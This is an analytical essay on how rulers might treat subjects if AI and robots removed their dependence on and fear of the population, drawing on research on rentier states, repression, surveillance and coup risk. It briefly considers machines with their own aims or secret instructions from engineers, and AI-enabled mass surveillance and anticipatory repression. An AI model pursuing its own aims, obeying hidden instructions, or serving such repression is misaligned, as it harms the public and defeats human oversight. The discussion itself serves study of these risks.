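# Neglect and cruelty by rulers who neither need nor fear their subjects

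## The question, and how AI could free a ruler from needing or fearing people

Monarchs, dictators and small governing groups have nearly always needed their subjects to grow food, pay taxes, keep records and serve in the army, and have had reason to fear a revolt. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce both the need and the fear. If machines did the work and the fighting, a ruler might no longer need the population or have anything to fear from it. Writers disagree widely about how such a ruler would treat people.

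Dependence is how much a ruler's income and power rest on what subjects produce, pay or do. Threat is the chance, as the ruler sees it, that subjects could remove or harm the ruler. Both vary by degree, and each can be high or low whatever the level of the other, which gives four combinations.

| | The ruler fears them | The ruler does not fear them |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler needs them | Louis XVI of France needed new taxes in 1789, called the Estates-General to get them, and lost his throne in the revolution that followed. | Leopold II, ruling the Congo from Belgium, needed villagers to gather rubber and had little reason to think they could remove him. |
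| The ruler does not need them | Saddam Hussein, whose state had lived on oil, needed little from the Marsh Arabs of southern Iraq but feared them as rebels after the uprising of 1991. | The Indian government needs nothing from the isolated islanders of North Sentinel, and they pose no danger to it. |

Drago and Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that states and large companies care about ordinary people almost entirely because of dependence and threat. People bring in a return, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. This account leaves out religion, affection, shame and vanity. Much of the disagreement about the bottom right-hand corner of the table is over how much those motives would matter once dependence and threat were gone.

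### What the ruler might do

A ruler in that corner could treat people in five ways.

- To torment people is to keep them alive and be cruel to them over a long time. Cruelty means causing suffering on purpose, either as a means (to frighten or punish) or as an end.
- To eliminate people is to kill them or drive them out.
- To abandon people is to withdraw support, or the means of living, from those who cannot replace it.
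- To ignore people is to leave them alone with enough land, tools and freedom to support themselves.
- To provide for people is to give them a living, or a good part of one, out of the ruler's own income.

Nothing stops a ruler from mixing these, for instance by providing for one group and tormenting another.

Ignoring and abandoning people are both forms of neglect, meaning a failure to provide or protect without any aim to hurt. They are easy to confuse because in both cases the ruler may appear to be doing nothing. Suppose a herder lives off a common pasture. If the ruler loses all interest in him but leaves the pasture open, the ruler is ignoring him, and the herder loses whatever the state used to supply but can otherwise carry on. If someone fences the pasture and the herder gets nothing in exchange, he has no way to live, and the ruler has abandoned him, even if nobody wished him any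 harm.

Most people alive today are in a weaker position than the herder with the open pasture. A clerk in a large city owns no grazing land and buys food with wages. If the wages stop and nothing replaces them, a ruler who does nothing has abandoned the clerk. To ignore the clerk without doing harm, the ruler would first have to hand over land and tools, or leave in place an economy in which people can still sell their work.

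Rulers who ignore people can also end up abandoning them without anyone deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, describes AI systems outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities could then become unaffordable even in a fast-growing economy. For example, a herder whom the ruler had left alone could lose his pasture once somebody wanted it for solar panels.

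### How dependence could end

According to Kulveit and colleagues, states mainly get labour, taxes and military service from their citizens. AI could in principle supply each of these.

At present, governments tax wages, spending and profits, so they gain when their citizens become more productive. This is one reason they pay for schools, roads and courts. If AI systems did most of the work, most taxable income would arise in the firms that owned them, and a better-educated population would add little to it. As a rough gauge, Drago and Laine compare the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, which got 11.5 percent of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022, with Saudi Arabia, which got about 75 percent from oil. A state that moved from the first pattern towards the second, with AI firms in place of oil, would have largely stopped depending on its people for revenue.

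A ruler with money still needs officials to interpret and carry out laws, and those officials can stall, take bribes or build up followings of their own. AI systems could do the same paperwork faster and more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction, which would make them attractive to a government that cares most about control. Robot armies could also replace soldiers. States historically needed willing recruits from the general population, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights, and a robot army would remove that reason.

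Rulers will probably need people longest for physical work. Drago and Laine expect that people might still earn something from manual labour while AI is confined to computers, but that these earnings would shrink as robots improved. Until robots can do the work, people have to mine the ore, build the power stations and repair the machines, and anyone who can stop this work has some power over the ruler. But this protects only the people who do those jobs, and a ruler could need fifty thousand technicians without needing the other fifty million inhabitants.

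### How threat could end

To bring down a government, discontented people have to find one another, gather in numbers, and either defeat the security forces or win them over. AI could interfere at every stage. Surveillance software can read more messages and track more people than human secret police could, so the ruler learns who the organisers are while they are still getting started. Automated policing could break up a gathering early or prevent it.

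The last stage matters most, since unarmed crowds seldom win by force. Kulveit and colleagues point to two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population its police and soldiers come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse an order, singly or as whole units, whereas machines built to obey would carry it out. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup wanted to send troops against the Russian parliament, but the troops would not storm it, and the coup collapsed within days.

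"Built to obey" is a large assumption. A ruler whose machines had their own aims, or took secret instructions from their engineers, would have to fear the machines or the engineers instead of the subjects. Foreign states and rivals inside the palace would also remain dangerous, though threat as defined above covers only subjects. The two changes need not happen together. If automation reached offices and factories well before it reached the police, a ruler would spend some years governing people who were no longer useful but could still revolt.

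How likely any of this is remains guesswork. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes surveillance, persuasion and military advantage as routes to an AI-backed totalitarian state that spreads across the world and never falls. Martin rates that outcome low in plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare, but says the ratings rest on intuition. These ratings also concern world domination, and a ruler could stop needing or fearing their own people without conquering other countries.

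By late 2026, AI and robots had reduced rulers' need for people most in soldiering, but only partly. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots had completed more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August, but in one brigade with its own robot battalion, about 19 tasks in 20 were supply runs or evacuations and 2 percent were combat. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which three flying drones and two ground robots, all controlled by human operators, killed a five-man Russian squad with no Ukrainian troops present. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported in November that Russian drones had defeated a larger robot assault. In administration, the United Arab Emirates announced in April that it aimed to move half of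 its government's sectors and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks independently (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). By November it had 17 partners for the project and planned to train 80,000 federal employees in AI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*), so the human staff seem likely to stay for now. AI has done less to free rulers from needing people in production and policing. No government yet lives on AI income as Kuwait has lived on oil, and police officers still make the arrests when software identifies a face in a crowd.

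### Rentier states

A ruler with an income from machines would most closely resemble one with an income from oil. Rents are income from a resource beyond the cost of extracting it. For example, a barrel of oil that costs 10 dollars to pump and sells for 70 yields 60 dollars of rent. A rentier state lives mainly on rents and taxes its people little. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, counts income as rent in this sense if it comes from outside the country, takes little work to generate, and goes mainly to the government.

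In the classic account, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) found that no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labour force in the Arab oil states produced and distributed the oil wealth, while everyone else took part in spending it. Oil supplied over 90 percent of government revenue. Rulers of these states have sometimes shared the money. Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait decided that part of the oil rent should go to the population, and from the early 1950s his government bought land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value. He wanted those families to have a stake in the new state.

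Income from AI could work for a ruler much as foreign oil money does, even if it arose at home. Beblawi insists that the rent must come from abroad, because domestic rent needs a vigorous productive sector to pay it. In 1987 such a sector meant a large class of working people whom the state could not do without, but an automated economy could be productive and employ hardly anyone.

### S-risks and "worse than extinction"

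Some writers who worry about unchecked rulers are less concerned about human extinction than about suffering that goes on and on, which they call s-risk, short for suffering risk. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk by a member of the Foundational Research Institute (later the Center on Long-Term Risk), defines it as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition combines scope (how many beings suffer) with severity (how badly each one does). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides the causes into incidental ones, where suffering is a by-product of some other goal, natural ones, where no agent brings it about, and agential ones, where someone intends the harm. Malevolent or vengeful people in control of powerful technology are an agential cause.

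A future is worse than extinction if it holds so much suffering that no future at all would be better. This differs from s-risk, which involves suffering on a cosmic scale, although the two often appear together. If a ruler kept a million people in agony and nobody else was left alive, many people would say that an empty world was better, even though a million victims are far too few for an s-risk. An s-risk also isn't necessarily worse than extinction. The Foundational Research Institute talk describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. The suffering there is vast, but whether such a universe is worse than nothing depends on how one weighs happiness against pain.

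### Why the evidence is indirect

No past ruler has been completely free of both the need for people and the threat they pose. Beblawi himself says that a pure rentier economy does not exist, and oil states still need people to extract the oil. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian governments need human agents to staff their security services, and those agents have families and opinions. The North Sentinel case is imperfect for the same reason. The Indian government neither needs nor fears the islanders, but it does need and fear several hundred million voters, some of whom would object if it harmed them, and this may partly explain its restraint.

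The remaining evidence comes from partial cases. Oil-rich states show how rulers behave when they depend little on their subjects and face varying degrees of threat from them. Mass killings show what has happened to people whom a government wanted to be rid of, and experiments can show what ordinary people do when they have power over others and expect no consequences. All three come from a world where those who gave orders still relied on other people to carry them out or tolerate them. There are five competing views of what would happen without that reliance.

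- Rulers are cruel chiefly because they feel threatened, so one with nothing to fear would have little reason to torture or imprison anybody.
- Rulers look after people who bring in revenue or could overthrow them, and would neglect people who did neither, which is the loss of incentive that Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.
- A ruler may kill or drive out people who are of no use and who occupy land or consume resources that the ruler wants for something else.
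- Some rulers would be cruel without any need to be, from sadism, hatred or a belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, warn of what malevolent people could do with advanced technology.
- A very rich ruler would provide for everyone, because a comfortable life for the whole population would cost such a ruler next to nothing.

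## The view that rulers are cruel because they feel threatened

Repression is state killing, torture, disappearance, imprisonment or intimidation used to control people. It has drawbacks for the ruler, who has to pay guards and informers, loses the work prisoners would have done, and may turn victims' families into enemies. On the first of the five views, rulers accept these drawbacks because repression gets rid of people who might overthrow them. A ruler whom nobody could threaten would therefore have no reason to continue it.

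Most research on repression now assumes something like this view. *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007) reviews forty years of that research. Until the 1970s, scholars tended to treat repression as a pathology of poor, overpopulated or autocratic countries. Later models don't depend on the leader enjoying repression, and instead assume that the leader weighs its benefits against its drawbacks, considers other ways of keeping control, and judges how likely it is to work.

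Some of the people who worry most about fanatical rulers similarly argue that a pure conqueror would have no reason to make anyone suffer for ever. Such a ruler wants territory or power, does not believe that the conquered deserve pain, and gains nothing by hurting them once they have submitted. A pure conqueror might also agree to spare people in exchange for something else, which a fanatic would probably refuse. Sceptics answer that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were among the worst atrocities in history and owed more to a huge imbalance of power than to fanaticism. That may be so, but those conquerors were taking land, labour or tribute from people who could resist, so the cases are better evidence about killing and exploitation than about endless torment.

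### How governments respond to dissent

The main evidence for this view is what Davenport calls the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness", which holds that when people challenge the status quo, the authorities generally respond with some form of repression. Every statistical study in the review found that dissent increased repression, though the studies covered different countries and periods and measured both in different ways. This is an unusually consistent finding for political science. Davenport and Loyle add in *The States Must Be Crazy* that violent challenges bring more repression than peaceful ones, as one would expect if governments were reacting to danger.

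Rulers also seem to repress less when repression could hurt them. Almost all studies find that democracies repress less, and one explanation is that voters can remove a government whose actions they think go too far. When researchers studied the components of democracy separately, constraints on the executive reduced repression the most. This evidence is less reassuring about a ruler with AI, because whatever removed the threat from subjects would probably remove those constraints too.

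The finding that repression often fails is harder for this view to explain. Depending on the study, repression reduces dissent, increases it, does one and then the other, or has no effect. To find out why governments persist, Davenport and Loyle studied the records of 15 American policing organisations on the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group, from 1968 to 1973. The authorities had a long-term plan to eliminate groups they considered dangerous to the country's political and economic order, so they took short-term failure as a reason to do more. They were still using repression as a tool, but some of the officers were also on a crusade against Black radicals and might well have kept going after the danger had passed.

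### Oil and the price of repression

If repression is a tool, rulers should use more of it when they lose less by it. DeMeritt and Young (2013) tested this in *A political economy of human rights* by looking at oil revenue. In their account, repression benefits rulers by removing threats, and its most immediate cost is lost tax. People whom the state has killed or imprisoned pay nothing, and people who see the state abusing their neighbours become less willing to pay. A government funded by oil loses little from this, so it should repress more in response to the same amount of dissent.

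They compared 141 states from 1977 to 1999. Their main measure was an index from 0 to 8 that combines killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. They repeated the analysis with the Political Terror Scale, which rates countries from 1 to 5 and has separate versions based on Amnesty International and US State Department reports. They measured oil both by whether fuel brought in more than a third of a country's export revenue and by the country's oil and gas rents per inhabitant.

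They used ordered logit, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes the probability that a country falls on each step of a scale. They held constant violent dissent (riots, guerrilla attacks and assassinations), war, democracy, income, population, mountainous terrain, the leader's job security and the previous year's repression. Both measures of oil were associated with more repression on all the scales. The table gives the results for the main index, in percentage points.

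| Repression score (8 is the worst) | Change in probability if the country is an oil exporter | Change in probability from the lowest to the highest oil and gas rents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −11.7 | −34.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 | +0.1 | +3.7 |

Being an oil exporter has a modest effect, mostly a move from mild to middling repression. The right-hand column looks more dramatic partly because it compares the two extremes of the data. But these are changes within a single year, given the previous year's repression, so they could build up over time.

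DeMeritt and Young suggest a reason why oil has less effect at the top of the scale. Oil money makes up for the tax that rulers immediately lose through repression, but brutality can still provoke revolt later, so oil-rich rulers have some reason to hold back. A ruler with a reliable robot army would lose that reason too, but would also have less to gain from repression. The whole argument depends on whether that gain would disappear entirely.

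The study is observational, so some other feature of oil states could explain the pattern. The main models do not include country fixed effects, which would compare each country with itself over time. They mostly compare countries such as Iraq and Denmark, which differ in many ways that the control variables miss. With an added indicator for the Middle East and North Africa, the result for export revenue held up on all three scales, but the result for rents per person stayed statistically significant on only one. Causation could also run backwards, since a government that ruins the rest of its economy through repression will end up with fuel as a larger share of its exports. Holding dissent constant also does not hold threat constant, because a terrified population may hate the government and stay quiet. Leaders with insecure jobs repressed clearly more in only two of the six main models,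 which fits poorly with the view that fear drives cruelty.

de Soysa and Binningsbø (2009), in *The Devil's Excrement as Social Cement*, found a similar pattern from 1980 to 2002 for minerals as well as oil. Resource-rich countries had more political terror whatever their level of autocracy and whether or not they were at war, though the effect was milder where there was more economic freedom. The two studies cover mostly the same years, so together they are worth less than two independent tests would be.

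Repression also rises before the oil money arrives. In *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression*, Carey, Bell and colleagues (2022) found that states repressed more in the years between the discovery of newly proved reserves and access to them. They argue that because everyone can see the government is about to become stronger, anyone thinking of rebelling has a reason to do it now, and the government has a reason to strike first. Cheaper repression cannot fully explain this increase, because the government still depends on its old sources of income (although it may be able to borrow against the oil).

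This may be the oil finding most relevant to AI. If people could see that a government would soon be able to do without them and control them with machines, their last chance to resist would be before the machines arrived, and the government would know this. So even if a completely secure ruler had no use for repression, the years just before the ruler became secure could be unusually violent.

### Would a ruler with nothing to fear stop?

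Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, in *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, model a ruler who wants to keep as much of the country's wealth as possible and subjects who divide their time between working and rebelling. Take the simple case in which a revolt would destroy none of the wealth, and the ruler has already paid for public services and the loyalty of the elite. To deter a revolt, the ruler must spend this share of the remaining wealth on security forces:

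share = *e* / (*e* + *w*)

Here *e* is how effective people are when they rebel, and *w* is the wage they give up by rebelling. If *e* is 0.25 and *w* is 1, the ruler has to spend 20 percent on repression. If surveillance and robot police cut *e* to 0.01, the figure falls to about 1 percent. In this model, a ruler whose subjects cannot fight at all faces no threat and spends nothing on repression.

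The result is very different if people lose their wages first. With *e* still at 0.25, a fall in *w* from 1 to 0.25 raises the ruler's spending from 20 to 50 percent, because people with little to lose are harder to deter. So a ruler who still feared the population but no longer needed it would repress more than before. The model does not cover cruelty for its own sake, since its ruler cares only about money.

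The claim that rulers who face no threat will not be cruel is an extrapolation from the evidence. The law of coercive responsiveness describes what happens when dissent rises, and it would still hold if rulers also had other reasons for cruelty that stayed constant.

A small threat may also be enough to make a ruler cruel if repression becomes very cheap. Suppose that staying in power is worth $100 billion to a ruler. A crackdown that costs $1 billion is worth the money only if it reduces the chance of losing power by more than one percentage point. If automated police could carry out the same crackdown for $1 million, it would be worth the money if it reduced that chance by more than one in 100,000. AI would probably reduce both the threat and the cost of repression, and a ruler would become milder only if the threat fell far enough to offset the lower cost.

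Evidence on secure leaders is mixed. In data on all states from 1990 to 2004, leaders with more secure jobs were less likely to start repressing, but repression under them was more severe when it occurred. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increased as one person gathered more of the power. This doesn't settle much, because a personal dictator answers to fewer people but may have more reason to fear them.

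Repression can also outlast its purpose. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, a book on periods of repression between 1976 and 2006, describes repression as slow to change and rarely ending unless something disturbs the ruling group. The book finds that democratisation does the most to end it, while sanctions, military intervention and international criticism do little. A ruler whom nobody could disturb might therefore continue the repression out of habit. Habit alone could sustain it for a long time, though it seems a weak reason to expect it to last for centuries.

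### Does better surveillance make rulers milder?

Surveillance offers a partial test of this view, because it makes a ruler safer without making subjects less useful. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the fact that people in dictatorships hide what they think. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented can keep the mildly discontented from protesting by funding welfare and public services for everybody. This is co-optation, or buying people's acquiescence with welfare, jobs or favours. A dictator who can identify the committed opponents can arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

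To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that the Chinese police introduced in some places before others. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the blacklist booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The next phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, which joined in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared changes in places that had the system with changes over the same years in places that did not yet have it.

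After the first phase, counties with the system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than other counties, depending on the statistical method. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 extra political prisoners per county per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the first phase was complete, and the shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending. This suggests that paying for security was not the only reason for the shortfall. Counties with the cameras had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, although Xu found no clear effect on school enrolment or welfare centres.

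The spending data stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase, and part of the extra police budget may have gone on running the system. The difference in political prisoners had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data don't show which. The first explanation would fit the view that repression ends when the threat does. Xu's argument also applies to stable dictatorships without large resource incomes, where the ruler still needs the public's work and worries about protest.

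Even so, this is evidence against the idea that safer rulers are automatically kinder. As the Chinese authorities got better at detecting threats, they arrested more people and were less generous to everyone else. Across dictatorships, digital repression has made older methods more effective rather than replacing them. Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which technology helps both protesters and the state. The state may end up stronger because the technology makes many kinds of abuse easier.

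Better information could still spare some victims. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) argue that a dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies, because this is the only way to be sure of catching those who are. They tested the idea against Stalin's three main waves of repression, using formerly secret archives. If their argument is right, Stalin would have killed far fewer people if he had had perfect information. Xu recounts that communist Bulgaria's secret police replaced mass repression with surveillance and selective arrests once they knew more about individual citizens.

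But surveillance would have to be extremely accurate to protect the innocent in this way. In a country of 50 million people with 500 real conspirators, software that wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else would flag about 500,000 innocent people. A ruler who did not need them as workers might not hesitate to lock them all up.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the falling cost of surveillance and the move towards acting before anything has happened. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and that the results feed into predictive policing. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* defines the "anticipatory repression" that follows as "preemptive acts of coercion, intimidation, and harassment to maintain control". *How AI is powering transnational repression*,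 from ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, warns that AI is making it easier and more attractive for governments to pursue critics abroad.

A government that punishes few people may have frightened everyone else into silence. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who weigh their desire to speak out against the punishment they expect. Many risk mild dissent when surveillance is patchy, but when it is perfect, only the bold defy the government openly and the rest say nothing. There is some evidence of this effect from China, where ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that facial recognition followed earlier protests and seemed to reduce later ones. If nearly everyone kept quiet, arrests could nearly stop while the threat of arrest remained as harsh as ever.

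### Threats that exist only in the ruler's mind

Rulers repress in response to the danger they perceive, which may differ greatly from the real one. Davenport says that researchers do not know what authorities perceive as a threat. It might be deaths, damage to property, the number of protesters, or just very strange behaviour. Between the 1930s and the 1960s the American Communist Party did little that was disruptive, yet the US government repressed it severely. Davenport's explanation is that governments react to what challengers want as well as what they do, and the communists wanted to replace the whole political and economic system.

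Davenport (2015) argues in *Licensing Repression Dissent Threats and State Repression in the United States* that governments sometimes announce a threat before any dissent has taken place, as in the Red Scare. This gives them a "license" to pursue people without the usual political consequences, such as losing office. The causation then partly runs the other way, because a government that already wants to go after somebody has a reason to find a threat. Ideologies can also give governments enemies to pursue in this way.

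Military superiority might therefore not be enough to make a ruler feel safe. A ruler who had spent a lifetime surviving real plots might see plots everywhere, even with an invincible robot army. Good information could correct such mistakes if the ruler believed it. But a surveillance agency whose budget depended on finding conspirators would have an incentive to keep reporting them even if there were none, and software trained on the agency's past arrests could easily keep flagging innocent people.

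### Rivals inside the regime

Most dictators who lose power lose it to people they know. Bove and colleagues cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. A ruler who has made the public powerless could therefore still have good reason to fear a coup.

A ruler's fear of a coup can make life worse for the public. Greitens (2016) begins *Dictators and their Secret Police* with the large differences in how many people dictatorships kill. Brazil's military junta killed about 18 people a year, and Argentina's about 1,280. According to the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's page on the book, much of the difference depends on what a ruler fears at the start of his rule. A ruler who mainly fears an uprising does best with a single security service that recruits widely. One who mainly fears a coup tends to split the service into competing agencies and fill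 them from a narrow group, so that no one chief becomes too strong. These agencies know less about the population, and their officers have career reasons to be brutal, so they hurt more people and choose their victims less carefully.

Rulers seem to treat the rivals themselves in a more calculated way. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* describes data on elites in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020, in which prison was the most common way to purge somebody. Rulers used it particularly on dangerous rivals, since a person who has only lost a job or gone into exile can still plot revenge. Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* shows that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, because they can then do it safely. A ruler who has just become secure may therefore be at his most dangerous to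 anyone who could threaten him later. Once no such person was left, he would no longer have this reason to purge.

AI would change which insiders a ruler has to fear. Machines could replace most of the officers who now have the means to stage a coup, but a few engineers, security chiefs or relatives might still know how to take control of the machines, and each of them would matter more to the ruler than a general does today. It is less clear that the public would suffer as a result, as it does in Greitens's account. Automated police have no careers to advance and need not lack information about the population, so a ruler could watch a dozen dangerous insiders closely and have no security reason to hurt the public.

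## The view that rulers neglect people they do not need

The second of the five views is that a ruler who neither needed nor feared people would stop paying for order, schools and clinics. Such a ruler would not wish anyone harm, but might have no reason to feed the public.

### The stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explains why even a selfish ruler would look after his subjects. He gives the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there seem to have preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit whose army robbed places and moved on. Olson argues that people who expect to lose everything to the next gang produce very little, which leaves little to steal. A bandit who settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share gives people a reason to work and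 save, so he ends up with more. He also gains by forbidding murder, since the victims would have paid tax. Olson compares this "stationary bandit" to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, put the argument into mathematical form. The ruler has an "encompassing" stake in the country's output, which limits how much he takes and makes him pay for public goods, meaning things that benefit everyone, such as order, courts and roads. He spends on these until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar in tax. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate the rule, which in words is:

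extra output from the last dollar of public spending = 1 / the ruler's share of output

A ruler who takes a third of any extra income stops spending once another dollar would raise output by less than three dollars, because he would get back less than he spent. His subjects would still gain from further spending.

The ruler also has to expect to stay in power. One who might lose power in two years gains more by seizing a factory than by taxing it until then. AI that made a ruler secure would give him reason to plan further ahead, and in Olson's theory this would be good for the population as long as people's work was still worth taxing.

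### A worked example

Suppose that a country's output is *A* × √*G*, where *G* is what the ruler spends on public goods and *A* measures how productive people are. The ruler takes half of the output and pays for *G* out of it:

ruler's net gain = ½ × *A* × √*G* − *G*

The ruler has the most left after public spending when *G* = *A*²/16. If *A* is 20, his best *G* is 25. Output is then 100, the people and the ruler each get 50, and he has 25 left after public spending. Raising *G* to 100 would double output to 200, but the ruler would then spend his whole share on public goods.

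Now suppose that AI brings the ruler another 1,000.

| | *A* | Income from AI | Best *G* | Ruler's net income | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| AI income, people as productive as before | 20 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,025 | 50 |
| AI income, people much less productive | 2 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1,000.25 | 0.5 |

The windfall alone leaves *G* unchanged, because the ruler gets the 1,000 whatever he does and spending 25 on the population still brings in 50. Public spending collapses only when people become less productive. If *A* falls to 2, the ruler is 40 times richer than he was before AI and spends a hundredth as much on public goods.

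Oil mostly adds income, so in this model an oil discovery gives a ruler no reason to close a school. But a ruler who already receives 1,000 might not bother to run schools to gain another 25. AI would add income and also make people's work worth less.

For a time AI could have the opposite effect by helping people work better. If *A* rose to 30, the best *G* would be about 56. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. A ruler in such a country would have good reason to invest more in people at first and then stop, perhaps while the same children were still at school. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills even earlier, as soon as they think machines will take over the work.

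The fall in *A* needs explaining, because AI would not make anyone worse at farming or nursing. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) repeats three reasons from the writer Matthew Barnett why wages might fall. Machine workers could become so plentiful that equipment, rather than labour, was scarce. Owners of land and other things in fixed supply could take a growing share of output. And people cannot compete with machines that cost less to run than a person costs to feed.

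All of this assumes that people and machines use the same land, energy and equipment. Villagers with their own fields could keep producing as much as before, and the ruler could keep taxing them and paying for their roads. He would lose interest in their work mainly if machines could produce more from the same fields, and then he would have a reason to take them, as with the herder's pasture.

### Public goods that help people organise

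In the example above, unearned income does no damage by itself. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) explains how it could. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them to organise a revolt. A ruler who fears a revolt can either provide more public goods to keep people content or withhold the ones that rebels would use. Withholding them shrinks the economy, which hurts a ruler who relies on taxes but matters much less to one with oil or foreign aid. Oil money also gives rebels more to fight for, so the ruler has more reason to fear a revolt.

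Suppose that, in the worked example, people are as productive as ever, with *A* at 20, but each unit of *G* raises the chance that the ruler loses everything by a tenth of a percentage point. A ruler with no other income would cut *G* only from 25 to about 24, because he has so little to lose. A ruler with an income of 1,000 from AI would cut it to about 6.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their theory on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their index of these public goods combined civil liberties, the number of radios, general strikes and whether figures for tax revenue were available. They counted a ruler as threatened if demonstrations, riots, strikes and similar events had become more common over five years. Among threatened rulers who relied on very few supporters, extra oil or aid worth 10 percent of the economy was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard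 deviation five years later. The extra oil or aid made no clear difference under the most democratic institutions.

The theory also implies that oil should do less harm where unrest is falling, but its estimated effect was slightly larger there. The evidence that oil is linked to lost freedoms therefore looks stronger than the evidence that rulers' fear of revolt explains the link. Unearned income seems to protect rulers, whatever their motives. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, estimate that extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of the economy roughly halves the risk that a ruler with few essential supporters will lose power.

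None of this explains why a ruler would close a clinic. Public health does little to help rebels organise, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith themselves say, so a frightened ruler could pay for doctors while shutting down newspapers. If machines had made revolt impossible, fear of revolt would no longer give him a reason to shut down the newspapers either.

### Bargaining between state and citizens

People can put pressure on a government without rebelling, by withholding something it wants. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness*, models a government considering raising taxes on a citizen with money to invest. The citizen can accept the increase, object to it, or use the money for something else. Wiens calls this last option "exit", and uses the word for any way of withdrawing support, such as voting for somebody else.

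Say that the citizen earns 100 a year and the government wants to raise the tax rate from 20 to 40 percent. At the higher rate the citizen would keep 60. If the next-best use of the money yields 50, the citizen will stay whatever happens, and the government can ignore any complaint. If it yields 70, the threat to leave is credible, and the government has to choose between getting 20 every year and getting 40 once. It keeps the tax low if

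*δ* ≥ 1 − (low tax rate / high tax rate)

where *δ* is what a dollar next year is worth to the government today. With these tax rates, that means at least 50 cents.

A government has a reason to treat people well only if it needs what they provide and they can withhold it. Leopold II needed the labour of Congolese villagers, which gave him a reason to use them, but they had little chance of refusing. This helps to explain why he treated them so badly.

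AI would leave most workers with neither source of bargaining power. If machines did the work, a ruler could do without clerks who went on strike, and the clerks would have nowhere to go if no other employer wanted them. Even technicians whom the ruler badly needed to keep the machines running might get little if no other country would take them in.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine turn these ideas into a forecast. They expect the intelligence curse to develop roughly as follows.

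1. Firms stop hiring junior staff when AI can do the same tasks for less, and then dismiss more senior people as the systems improve. Firms that hold back lose business to competitors that do not.
2. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land. Cafés and shops close because their customers have no money.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI companies and lose their financial reason to fund schools, even if parents would still like human teachers.
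4. People without money or useful skills have no way to make demands.
5. A government that taxed AI companies to support everyone could fall behind rival states, which discourages even those governments that would like to help.

Most people would then depend on charity, and might not get any.

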